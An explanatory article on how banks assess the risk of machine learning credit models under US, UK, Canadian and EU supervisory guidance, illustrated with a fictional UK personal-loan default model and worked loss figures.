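# Model risk assessment of machine learning models in banks

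## Models, model risk and who reviews them in a bank

A model risk assessment is a bank's judgement of how much harm a model could do in a given use, whether because the model is wrong or because people misuse its output. The bank drafts the assessment before independent reviewers check the model, completes it when deciding whether to approve the model, and repeats it for as long as the model stays in use.

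Banks use models to decide who gets credit, value financial instruments, measure risk and work out how much capital they need, according to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks.) A traditional credit model is a formula with a modest number of inputs, which an analyst has chosen and can explain one by one. Developers build a machine learning model by running an algorithm that searches past data for the relation between the inputs and the outcome. That relation can be far more complex than anything a person would write down, and harder to inspect. Lending is one of the main uses of such methods in the financial industry. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), credit risk modelling (54%) came just behind fraud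 detection (58%) among risk and compliance uses of AI.

### A loan model as the example

A fictional UK bank lends £600 million a year in personal loans to 60,000 borrowers, an average of £10,000 each. It has chosen gradient-boosted trees for a new model to predict which applicants will default. A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain sum, and assigns a prediction to each group. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs together.

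The model predicts that 3.0% of borrowers will default within a year, which means 1,800 defaults. If large and small loans default equally often, the defaulted loans will be worth £18 million. The bank loses 60% of a loan's value when the borrower defaults, so its expected loss on a year's lending is £10.8 million.

The bank also has internal model approval, which lets it use its own models to calculate its regulatory capital, the financial cushion it must hold against losses.

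### Which guidance applies, and with what force

*Model risk management principles for banks* (Bank of England, 2023), known as SS1/23, is a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the larger investment firms under PRA supervision if they have approval to use internal models for credit risk, market risk or counterparty credit risk. A firm that gains its first approval has twelve months to comply. The statement does not apply to firms without approval or to UK branches of foreign banks, though the PRA suggests that they may find the principles useful.

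Approval determines only which firms the principles cover. The Bank of England applies them to every type of model that informs a covered firm's business decisions, whether bought or built, so they apply to the loan model even if the bank never uses it to calculate capital. SS1/23 is a statement of expectations, not a statute, but firms must still assess themselves against it at least once a year, give the PRA the assessment if asked, and name a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

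The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as letter SR 11-7, shaped model risk management in US banks for fifteen years. It applied to all banking organisations under Federal Reserve supervision, as appropriate to their size and complexity, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The OCC announced the change to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

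The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares this with an earlier figure of $1 billion. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many models or complex ones, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking.

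The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that their guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could fault a bank for lending heavily on the basis of a model that nobody has properly checked, if that amounts to an unsafe practice.

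Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has adopted a new *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. The 2017 version it replaces applies only to deposit-takers. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that pension plans remain excluded.

### What counts as a model

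The definition of a model determines which tools a bank must put through this process. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The Bank of England's definition is wider. The method can rest on mathematical theory alone and need not be complex. The inputs can be qualitative or based on expert judgement, and the output can also be qualitative, such as a category instead of a number. Three ordinary tools show where the two definitions differ.

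The simplest case is a spreadsheet that adds up the balances of all outstanding loans. The American agencies expressly exclude it as simple arithmetic. The British definition covers mathematical techniques that turn input into output, as addition does, but the PRA counts such quantitative methods as models only if their outputs are estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and therefore uncertain by nature. A total is either right or wrong, so the bank should check that the spreadsheet adds up correctly, but there are no modelling assumptions to question.

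A rule-based filter is harder to classify. Suppose the bank automatically rejects every applicant who is under 18 or who went bankrupt in the past year. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, so long as no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. If an analyst chose the one-year cutoff by estimating how default rates fall with time since bankruptcy, the exclusion would be debatable. The filter is not a model in Britain either, but the PRA asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to deterministic methods that are complex and materially affect business decisions. That might cover a filter with several hundred interlocking rules that decide most applications, but hardly one with only these two.

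The definitions diverge most over a text classifier, for example a program trained on old complaints that sorts each new letter into "possible fraud", "poor service" or "other". Under SS1/23 this is plainly a model. Its status under SR 26-2 is less clear, because the definition requires a quantitative estimate and the program outputs a label. Many classifiers compute a probability for each category and then pick the highest, so a bank can reasonably treat the probability as the estimate. The agencies also state that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The OCC (2026) repeated this in a framework for its examiners, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) dates to 4 November. On balance, SR 26-2 seems to cover the trained classifier. It would not cover a chatbot that staff prompt for the same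 label, because it excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions).

American and Canadian supervisors have moved in opposite directions on what counts as a model. The 2026 American definition adds the word "complex" and drops "mathematical", as Orrick points out. The law firm expects some banks to remove simple rule-based systems, spreadsheet calculations and approaches with qualitative inputs from their lists of models. The agencies do not explain how complex a method must be, so a bank could argue about whether a plain ten-variable scorecard qualifies. In Canada, the law firm DWW notes, the old guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, whereas the new one covers anything that processes input data to generate results. Financial institutions asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had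 left the definition "intentionally broad".

Canada's broad definition of a model burdens banks less than it might appear to, because OSFI lets them exempt models of negligible risk from most of the requirements. This seems better than a narrow definition, because a bank has to look at a tool before exempting it, whereas a narrow definition may exclude the tool before anyone has asked what it does. The loan model fits either definition, since it is complex and statistical and its output is a probability.

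### Model risk

Model risk is the potential for harm from errors in a model or misuse of its output, two sources that the Federal Reserve and OCC set out in 2011. Errors can enter at any stage from design to computer code. For example, developers may draw an unrepresentative sample, choose a poor approximation or use bad data. A bank can also misuse a model that has no errors, such as by taking one that predicts default well on personal loans and applying it to small-business loans, where it may do badly. If customers or the economy change, a bank can also end up using a model in conditions it wasn't designed for without ever deciding to.

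Model risk is different from credit risk, which is the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The £10.8 million that the example bank expects to lose is credit risk; the bank knows about it and can charge enough interest to cover it. Model risk is the possibility that the predicted default rate of 3.0% is wrong. If 4.0% of borrowers default, the loss is £14.4 million, and the bank has not priced or planned for the extra £3.6 million. The bank may also have turned away good customers and accepted bad ones, a cost that an average default rate does not show.

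Supervisors differ over which harms they include in model risk. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies refer to "adverse financial consequences". The Bank of England refers to adverse consequences generally, and lists financial loss, a weaker prudential position, breaches of law or regulation, and damage to reputation. OSFI's definition refers to financial impact, but its examples include operational and reputational consequences.

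The 2011 American text also named reputation, and dropping it fits a wider change in policy. The OCC announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for reputation risk. In April 2026, a week before SR 26-2 appeared, the OCC and the FDIC published a final rule to the same effect.

The difference can change the result of an assessment. The loan model might predict default accurately overall but lead the bank to refuse one group of applicants in a way that breaks discrimination law. A British assessor counts the breach itself as a consequence of model risk. An American assessor who keeps to the wording of SR 26-2 counts it only to the extent that it costs the bank money, for instance through fines or compensation. The bank must obey the law in both countries, but in the American case the legal question may be left to a compliance department that had no part in rating the model.

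Risk also builds up across models. Under both the American and British texts, banks should consider it in aggregate, because models often share data or assumptions, and one model's output may be another's input. If the example bank also used the loan model's default probabilities to set interest rates and forecast losses, a mistake in the model would affect those rates and forecasts too.

### From development to retirement

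The Bank of England divides the work over a model's life into core modelling (development, implementation and use), validation, and other controls such as limits on use. Validation is the independent check of whether a model is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. OSFI lists the stages as design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, but says they need not follow that order. Banks often go back a step, for example when validators return a model to its developers.

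Work on the loan model would probably begin with the lending department. Its managers will be the model users, who rely on the output to make decisions, and users typically supply the business reason for a new model. The model developers then design, build, test and document it, starting from a written statement of purpose because the choice of data and method depends on it. Their tests would include predictions for loans kept out of the training data (out-of-sample testing) and for loans from a different period (out-of-time testing). The Federal Reserve describes model development as "not purely a technical exercise"; the developers' judgement shapes the model's assumptions, which in turn affect its risk.

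Each model also has a model owner, who is accountable for its development, implementation and use. In the example, this could be the head of personal lending. The owner makes sure that the bank records the model in its model inventory, the central record of its models, and assigns it to the right tier, the risk rating that determines how closely the bank will check it. This rating can be provisional at first. OSFI, for example, allows a temporary rating that the bank confirms when it reviews or approves the model.

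The main task of model validators is to give an objective opinion on whether a model is adequate for its particular use. OSFI calls them reviewers and uses "validation" and "review" interchangeably. Validators examine the concept and the data, verify that the bank has implemented the model correctly, and test whether it keeps working. A model approver, who may be a single executive or, often, a model risk committee, usually makes the final decision by weighing the validators' findings against the amount of risk the bank is willing to take.

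Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but the bank should then inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. OSFI refused banks a general grace period for updates to models from outside suppliers, but it too lets them set an exceptions policy for limited and specific applications.

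Once the loan model is running, its users take on more of the responsibility. Under SS1/23 they are accountable for using it only for its intended purpose and for taking its known limitations into account. A loan officer who applies even a good model to a type of loan it was not built for has breached that duty. Owners, users or developers may routinely monitor the model's performance, and validators consider whether the monitoring is adequate. After retiring the model, the bank keeps it on record for a time because it can serve as a fallback or as a benchmark for its successor.

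Internal audit is separate from this sequence. Auditors examine whether the bank's arrangements work, rather than validating the loan model a second time. They check whether validators have the skills and standing they need, owners follow the policies, and controls match the risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that auditors who do carry out some validation should take no part in judging the overall framework. The board of directors sits above all these groups. In the British scheme, it decides how much model risk the bank will accept and is supposed to challenge the outputs of the most material models itself.

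The PRA and OSFI both allow a model's owner to also be its developer or user, which is hard to avoid in a small team. Supervisors worry, however, when the same person develops and validates a model.

### Effective challenge

The guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. All three qualities are necessary. A validator who has never worked with boosted trees may miss a flaw in the loan model, and one whose bonus depends on the model's launch may avoid looking for it. A validator who lacks standing may report the flaw, only for the lending department to go ahead anyway.

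Complaints from a model's users are no substitute for review. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that users tend not to challenge results that favour them. For example, lending managers with volume targets will soon notice a model that rejects too many applicants. They have much less reason to query one that accepts too many, and the losses that would reveal the error take months to appear.

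The 2011 guidance and SR 26-2 differ on how separate reviewers must be from model developers to count as independent. The 2011 guidance said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and that the incentive to challenge is stronger when reviewers are more separate from development and their pay is well designed. SR 26-2 still asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where reviewers sit in the organisation. Orrick reads this as a notable shift away from structural independence.

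The change has some merit, because a separate department can still produce superficial reviews, and a small bank may have only two people who understand the model. But outsiders can see who reports to whom more easily than they can judge how rigorous a review is, so a bank that relaxes the separation of reporting lines needs other evidence of rigour. The example bank has less latitude, because the Bank of England holds that validators should have no part in developing a model and no stake in whether it is approved. Banks can achieve this in different ways, for example through separate reporting lines and incentives, or by having an independent party review the test results.

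## How a model risk assessment differs from validation

Validators check whether a model works for its stated use. Risk assessors estimate how much harm would follow if the model failed or someone misused it, and judge whether the bank should accept that risk.

The two questions call for different evidence. Validators checking the loan model would compare its predictions with what borrowers did. They might report that it predicted a default rate of 3.0% for a past year in which the true rate was 3.1%. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the bank would lose if the model's predictions were badly wrong. To estimate that loss, the bank needs to know that it relies on the model for £600 million of lending a year, and that each percentage point of extra defaults adds £3.6 million to its losses.

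Two banks can therefore use the same model, get the same validation results and reach different assessments. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies make this point in SR 26-2, and the Bank of England applies it within banking groups. A subsidiary may rely on its parent's validation of a shared model only if it checks that the data and assumptions suit its own use. The validation must also have been rigorous enough for the tier the model would have if the subsidiary stood alone. A model used for 1% of a group's lending may be used for all of one subsidiary's lending, so that subsidiary needs its own rating even if it reuses the parent's test results.

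### Three judgements with one name

"Model risk assessment" can refer to any of three judgements. The earliest is a rating that assigns the model to a tier before anyone has independently tested it. The bank bases this rating on what it already knows, such as the model's purpose, the size of the portfolio and the kind of data and method involved. Under SS1/23, a bank's policies should specify who makes this rating, what data they use, who approves it and how often they repeat it.

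At approval, the bank judges residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for validation findings, limits on use and other controls. If validators report that the loan model underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants, the approver has to decide whether the bank can accept that risk, perhaps on condition that a human underwriter handles those applications.

The bank also assesses the risk of all its models in aggregate. This assessment is not tied to a particular stage in any one model's lifecycle, and it can change when the bank adds or alters another model.

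"High risk" means different things in the first rating and in the judgement of residual risk. As a first rating, it is not a criticism but means that a lot depends on the model or that the model is complicated, so validators should examine it closely. At approval, it means that serious problems remain after validation, which is a reason to refuse the model or restrict its use. Ideally, a bank's most important models have a high first rating and low residual risk.

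### Cases in which the answers differ

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies point out that even a "fundamentally sound model" can be high-risk if it is misused. Suppose the example bank starts to offer seven-year loans, lends £100 million this way and uses the loan model to help set the interest rate. The model correctly predicts that 3.0% of the new borrowers will default within one year, but the pricing managers treat 3.0% as the share who will ever default. If 12% default over the seven years, the bank has priced in a loss of £1.8 million but could lose as much as £7.2 million.

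The validators' original report was correct, but it covered a different use of the model. They would have spotted the problem if the bank had asked them to check the model for pricing seven-year loans, but someone first has to notice that the use has changed.

Both sets of guidance address this gap. The American agencies suggest that a bank extending a model's use should consider further analysis of the new use and review whether its existing controls are enough. The Bank of England wants banks to compare intended with actual use in the model inventory, and to monitor for any use beyond what was intended. For material models, it treats such use as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support.

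The opposite case is a weak model on which little depends. The example bank might have a model that forecasts how many customers will phone each morning and is often wrong by 20%. Validators would have to call this poor performance, but it only means that some customers wait a few minutes longer or some staff have little to do, so the bank may reasonably decide to leave the model alone. Under SR 26-2, risk management for a model that the bank considers immaterial may consist of identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions in which it could become material. Watching for those conditions matters most here, because the same 20% error could do much more harm if the bank later used the forecast to staff the line for borrowers in financial difficulty.

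In a third kind of case, validators discover something that changes the first rating. The example bank's expected loss of 60% on a defaulted loan comes from a second, older model, which estimates how much the bank will recover from borrowers who default. Suppose validators find that developers built this model using only loans sold in branches, although most borrowers now apply online. The recovery estimates would then be less certain, though not necessarily wrong. The Bank of England expects firms to consider unrepresentative data when they assign a model's tier. It also expects the tier to reflect any use of alternative data, such as social-media feeds, and how extensively developers have compared the model with other possible models, known as challenger models.

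The expectation about challenger models fits awkwardly with the idea of inherent risk, which the Bank of England defines as risk before any action to manage it. A missing comparison is a gap in testing, not a property of the model. A bank can keep the two judgements reasonably distinct by sorting findings by subject. Findings about the model's data, design or use can change its tier, while a failed performance test counts mainly towards residual risk. A missing comparison is a sensible exception and can also change the tier, because without a comparison the bank has less reason to trust its performance figures.

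### The circular relation between tier and validation

The tier determines how closely validators examine a model, but the Bank of England also expects validation to include an independent reassessment of the tier and of the accuracy of the information behind it. Taken literally, this is circular, because a bank needs the right tier to plan the validation but can only confirm the tier by validating the model.

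A bank can begin validation with a provisional risk tier, which needs to be reasonable but not necessarily correct. OSFI's temporary rating works this way. The model's owner describes its purpose, portfolio, data and method, and the bank assigns a provisional tier. Validators first check the description. If they find that the model belongs in a higher tier, they add the tests required for that tier. The bank confirms the final tier when it approves the model. If the bank leaves any downgrade until validation is complete, a model in a three-tier system can move up at most twice, so the reassessment must end.

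This works as long as the basic checks that every model receives are enough to reveal a wrong rating. If only a deeper test would reveal that a rating is too low, the mistake goes unnoticed, because the low rating means that nobody runs that test.

Suppose the recovery model's owner recorded years ago that its output went only into a monthly management report, and the bank put the model in its lowest tier. For that tier, validators read the documentation and repeat a few calculations. Since then, the pricing team has begun to use the model's 60% figure to set the interest rate on every new loan. Validators would discover this if they traced where the output goes, but the bank requires that only in higher tiers. The documentation still describes a minor model, so they confirm the tier.

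Later checks may not correct a wrongly low rating either, because under SS1/23 a model's tier also affects how often it is monitored and revalidated. A wrongly high rating is easier to correct. Validators do some unnecessary work, but their deeper tests show that little depends on the model, and the bank can then move it to a lower tier. This is a good reason to choose the higher tier when in doubt, but the model's owner has a reason to prefer the lower one, which usually means a quicker launch. Under SS1/23, the owner also supplies the information needed for validation.

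During the PRA's consultation, respondents asked it to specify how often and how thoroughly banks should validate models in the lowest tier. Such a minimum would limit the damage when a bank rates a model too low. The Bank of England declined to set one, saying that it would not suit all firms, risks and types of model. That is a fair point about a bank with hundreds of minor models, but it leaves each bank to work out how to find its own rating errors.

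SS1/23 provides a partial safeguard. Banks should periodically have an informed party review the tiering approach as a whole, including whether the information behind the ratings is relevant and available. A bank could go further at modest cost by tracing the output of every model and fully validating a random sample from the lowest tier. If that tier has 200 models and 10 have the wrong rating, a sample of 20 has about a two in three chance of including at least one of the 10. Finding one would give the bank reason to look again at the rest.

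### Who should make each judgement

Ratings are more likely to be wrong when the people who assign them benefit from the result. Developers and owners want approval quickly. Validators have less stake in the launch, but a low tier reduces their workload. If they also set the tier, they can hardly reassess it independently.

Large banks often have a separate model risk management function, which usually creates the framework and the controls. The Bank of England notes that this function may be separate from validation and have different responsibilities. In the example bank, the head of personal lending could supply the facts about the loan model, the model risk function could assign the provisional tier, and validators could check both. A committee would then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

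Separate teams have disadvantages too. Validators who have spent weeks testing a model usually know more about its weaknesses than anyone on the committee, and some of that knowledge is lost when they reduce it to a short report. A small bank may also have too few specialists for three teams.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow American agencies put rigour ahead of structure, which leaves more room for such constraints. They still give misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest, and they recommend clear roles and accountability.

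Their argument about rigour is more convincing for validation than for the wider assessment. Another expert can check a validator's tests by repeating them, but can't check a judgement that a possible loss of £3.6 million is acceptable in the same way, so it matters more who made that judgement and what they stood to gain. At least for the most material models, it seems worth having someone outside the business line make it, even if the bank is flexible about where its validators sit in the organisation.

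Because the example bank has internal model approval, the Bank of England expects it to demonstrate independence through separate reporting lines for all its models. Validators should therefore not report to the same managers as a model's developers and owners.

### The risk of all models in aggregate

A bank can validate each of its models separately and still not know how much it could lose if several are wrong at once. The loan model predicts a default rate of 3.0%, and the recovery model predicts that the bank will lose 60% of each defaulted loan. If the default rate is 4.0% instead, the bank loses £3.6 million more than expected. If the default rate is right but the bank loses 75% of each defaulted loan, the extra loss is £2.7 million. If both errors occur at once, the extra loss is £7.2 million, more than the £6.3 million sum of the two, because the bank loses a larger share of a larger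 number of loans.

Errors in the default model and the recovery model may well occur together. If the developers of both models used data from years of low unemployment, a recession could raise defaults and reduce recoveries at the same time, since borrowers who have lost their jobs have less money to repay their loans. A validator who looked only at the recovery model might consider its error tolerable.

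The Federal Reserve and the other agencies count shared data, shared methods, links between models, and anything else that could affect several models at once as sources of aggregate risk. For example, if a supplier of credit histories changed how it records missed payments, every model that uses those records might become less accurate on the same day, including models in the lowest tier.

SS1/23 allows each business line to keep its own model inventory, but the bank should also have a firm-wide one that helps it identify direct and indirect dependencies between models. An indirect dependency exists, for example, when the pricing team uses a loss forecast without knowing that the recovery model feeds into it. If a bank adjusts a model whose output another model uses, it should assess the effect on the second model and tell the owners and users concerned. The board should receive reports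 on significant model risks, whether from one model or several, and the responsible senior manager should act promptly if aggregate risk threatens to exceed what the board has agreed to accept.

Neither SR 26-2 nor SS1/23 contains a formula for adding up model risk, and a count of models by tier is a poor substitute because ten minor models with nothing in common may matter less than three that depend on the same data. A bank can learn more by assuming that a shared input is wrong, following the error through every model that uses it, and estimating the combined effect on losses, prices and capital. The result depends on which errors the bank thinks of, so it is better for comparing dependencies than for producing one reliable total.

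### Developer testing, internal audit and data protection

Developers test a model to find out whether it works as intended and to choose between candidate versions. Validators may run the same tests on the same data, but they are supposed to examine the developers' evidence critically, including what the developers left out. Developer testing contributes to the model risk assessment in the same way that validation does. Comparing two versions of the loan model may show that one predicts default slightly better, but not whether the improvement justifies a model that is harder to understand.

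Internal auditors examine the bank's process, not the individual model, and the Bank of England wants them to report their findings to the board. An auditor might check whether 30 ratings followed the bank's policy and used accurate information. If the auditor found the recovery model in the wrong tier, the main finding would be about the process that allowed the mistake. The owner and the model risk function would still have to correct the rating.

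Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in ways that are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessors consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, how it could affect the people concerned and how to reduce the risks. For example, the bank might improve the loan model by adding customers' card payments, some of which reveal medical treatment. Validators might welcome the extra accuracy, but the data protection assessors might conclude that the bank should not use this information. An unauthorised person who obtained it could also harm customers, even if the model's predictions were accurate.

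### The EU's rules for credit scoring

The European Union's AI Act places additional legal duties on uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example. Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry, says the category covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that scores only companies would therefore fall outside the entry for credit scoring.

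"High-risk" in this sense is a legal category based on the system's use, so a bank cannot take a model out of it by assigning the model a low tier. A scoring model used for £1 million of personal loans could be immaterial to a large bank but still high-risk under the Act.

Suppose the example bank, which lends in the UK, also used the loan model to decide on applications at a branch in Ireland. It would then be what the Act calls a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. A deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk credit-scoring system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the bank would have to describe the lending process in which it will use the model, and how long and how often it intends to use it. The assessment would also cover the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific harms they might suffer,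 the arrangements for human oversight, and what the bank will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The bank must update this information when it goes out of date, and must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for this category, including Article 27 of the Act, to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards to help firms comply were not ready. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

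A bank that starts using its model before December 2027 may avoid the duties for longer. The amended Act will apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Adding a new source of data and rebuilding the trees might well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining on recent loans would. Model risk guidance has no such exemption for older models, so the example bank would have to keep assessing this one whether or not the Act applied.

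The same regulation makes it easier to combine the rights assessment with a data protection impact assessment. Where the two overlap, the bank may cite or copy the relevant sections of the data protection assessment, but it still has to carry out the rights assessment. ECNL, a European civil liberties non-profit, welcomes this outcome in *AI Omnibus*. It reports that some companies and trade groups wanted to remove the requirement altogether, and argues that data protection assessments are no replacement because organisations do not publish them and, in practice, they do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

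The bank can also reuse parts of its model risk assessment, such as the description of the model's purpose and the limits on its use. The estimate of harm is harder to reuse because it mainly covers harm to the bank. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 200 reliable applicants a year, most of them recent immigrants with short credit histories. If the bank would have earned £500 on each loan, it loses £100,000, which is trivial compared with £600 million of lending. But some of those applicants may be unable to replace the car they need for work, or may turn to a much more expensive lender. The rights assessment has to cover these consequences even if they cost the bank nothing.

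## What makes a machine learning model inherently risky

The loan model's provisional tier depends partly on its inherent risk, that is, on how easily a model of this kind can go wrong.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies tie inherent risk to a model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and constraints on its data. The Bank of England defines inherent risk more broadly, as risk before any action to manage it. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks banks to rate size and purpose separately, as materiality, although the definition alone would include the size of the loan book, because a bigger book means a bigger impact. The PRA uses inherent risk for the other half of a model's tier, a complexity rating that covers the input data, the method and its assumptions, the implementation, and how often and how widely the bank uses the model.

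A bank could count a model's wide use twice, once in the materiality rating and again in the complexity rating. The bank uses its loan model to decide £600 million of lending, which already makes the model material. This heavy use should raise the complexity rating only if it creates extra ways for the model to fail, for example because three different computer systems run copies of it.

Both definitions leave out controls, so the bank has to decide what counts as a control. Suppose developers constrain the loan model so that its predicted risk never rises when an applicant's income rises. The constraint is part of the model and lowers its inherent risk. An underwriter who reviews doubtful applications also makes losses less likely, but the bank could reassign the underwriter without changing the model, so that protection belongs in the assessment of residual risk.

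### Many interacting variables

A traditional scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each characteristic, so a missed payment counts the same for everyone. In a decision tree, the effect of one characteristic depends on the others. A missed payment might sharply lower the score of a 22-year-old renter but barely change that of a 50-year-old homeowner. If the two groups do differ in this way, this makes the model more accurate. But a model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs of inputs and 9,880 groups of three, too many for anyone to review.

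Some combinations of borrower characteristics will look informative by chance. When 3.0% of borrowers default, a random group of 40 past borrowers has a 30% chance of containing no defaults. An algorithm that searches thousands of small groups will find many such groups and may treat them as safe. Developers can require each group to contain several hundred borrowers, but the model may then miss real patterns in small groups.

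Tree models cannot follow a trend beyond their data. If no past borrower spent more than half of their income on debt repayments, the trees have no split between 50% and 80%. An applicant at 80% therefore gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical applicant at 50%, despite probably being much riskier. The Bank of England calls the range of the data used to build a model its operating boundaries, and expects banks to assume that model risk is higher outside them. The boundaries include how variables move together, so an applicant can fall outside them if each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

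### Unrepresentative and unstructured data

A model can learn its data correctly and still mispredict defaults among new applicants if the mix of borrowers changes. Suppose 80% of the bank's past borrowers were existing customers, of whom 2.5% defaulted, and 20% came from price-comparison websites, of whom 5% defaulted, giving an overall default rate of 3.0%. If the websites now supply 40% of borrowers, the overall rate rises to 3.5%. A model with no input that distinguishes the two groups would still predict 3.0%, and the bank would have 300 more defaults than expected, at a cost of £1.8 million.

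Recording where each applicant came from would fix that error. It would help less if the bank had made only 50 loans through the websites, because the model would have too few examples to learn from.

Unstructured data, such as free text or images, have no predefined format. If the bank wants to use the descriptions on applicants' account statements, another program must first sort them into categories such as rent, wages and gambling. That program makes its own mistakes. If it classes a charity lottery as gambling, people who give to charity this way will look riskier, even though the loan model works as its developers intended. The PRA also lets banks consider potential bias in the data or design when they rate a model's complexity. Validators test for unfair outcomes later, but the bank can already note that an input such as postcode may stand in for ethnicity.

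### No outcomes for rejected applicants

The loan model learns from labels, which here are records of whether each borrower defaulted. The bank has labels only for people it lent to.

Suppose a bank's old rules rejected anyone who had missed a payment in the past year, unless an underwriter made an exception. Out of 10,000 such applicants, underwriters accepted 500, mostly people who gave a convincing explanation over the phone, and 4% of them defaulted. The data don't record what was said on the phone, so a new model trained on the accepted loans predicts a default rate of about 4% for anyone with a similar application form. If the true rate among the rejected applicants is 15%, and the bank now accepts 5,000 of them, 750 will default instead of the predicted 200. At an average loss of £6,000, the 550 extra defaults will cost the bank £3.3 million.

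Ordinary testing would not reveal this error, because the loans that developers hold back for testing also come from accepted applicants. The American agencies' list of factors does not mention rejected applicants, but it includes "data constraints", which describes the problem well. A scorecard has the same gap in its data, but the danger is greater with a flexible model, which can learn a separate pattern from the 500 exceptions. The danger also grows when the bank plans to accept people whom it used to reject.

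The bank could measure the error by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally turn down. With 200 loans and a default rate of 15%, it would lose £180,000, before counting the interest it earned. This is much less than £3.3 million, although the bank would knowingly lend to some people who cannot repay.

### Tuning, reproducibility and automatic retraining

Before training the model, developers choose settings such as the number of trees, how many questions each tree can contain, and how strongly each tree corrects the earlier ones. Two versions with different settings can be equally accurate overall but produce different decisions for some individuals. Suppose each version would accept 60,000 applicants, 57,000 of whom are the same people. Each would then also accept 3,000 people whom the other would reject, so the decision for these 6,000 applicants depends on technical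 settings.

Trying many settings makes test results look better than they should. If developers compare 200 versions of a model on the same held-back loans and keep the best, part of its lead is luck, and it will probably do slightly worse on new applicants than it did in the test. Testing it on loans that nobody used to choose the settings gives a more accurate result.

Boosting programs often train each tree on a random part of the data. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so a different seed produces a slightly different model. The Bank of England counts results that are hard to reproduce as a source of model risk. Suppose a validator rebuilds the loan model and gets an average prediction of 3.2% instead of 3.0%. Without the original seed, data and software version, the validator cannot tell whether the cause is chance, a revised record or a programming error. Keeping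 the seed solves this problem, but someone still has to train the model with several seeds to find out how much the results depend on the choice of seed.

If a model retrains automatically, the bank may soon be using a version that no validator has seen. Suppose the loan model retrains every month, and a software change starts to record missing incomes in the loan history as zero. Most of these borrowers had ordinary salaries and repaid, so the next version treats an income of zero as fairly safe and starts to accept people who have no income. It is unclear what counts as a model change for AI models, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements. For the first rating, it is enough to record whether the model can change without a person's approval.

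### Predicting a model's output and explaining how it works

The Bank of England also lets banks consider a model's interpretability, meaning how easily someone can predict what it will do, and its explainability, meaning how well someone can understand its workings in non-technical terms.

Bank staff may understand how a model works without being able to predict its output, or the reverse. A loan model that adds up many small decision trees is easy to describe in outline, but nobody can predict its output for a particular applicant without running it. Staff who use a credit score bought from a supplier may learn from experience that a missed payment lowers the score by about 40 points, even though the supplier keeps the formula secret.

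Other bodies define explainability and interpretability differently. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability is about why a model produced an output, and interpretability is about how its inner workings produced it. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the two terms almost the other way round. A bank should therefore write down what it means by each term, especially if it operates in several countries.

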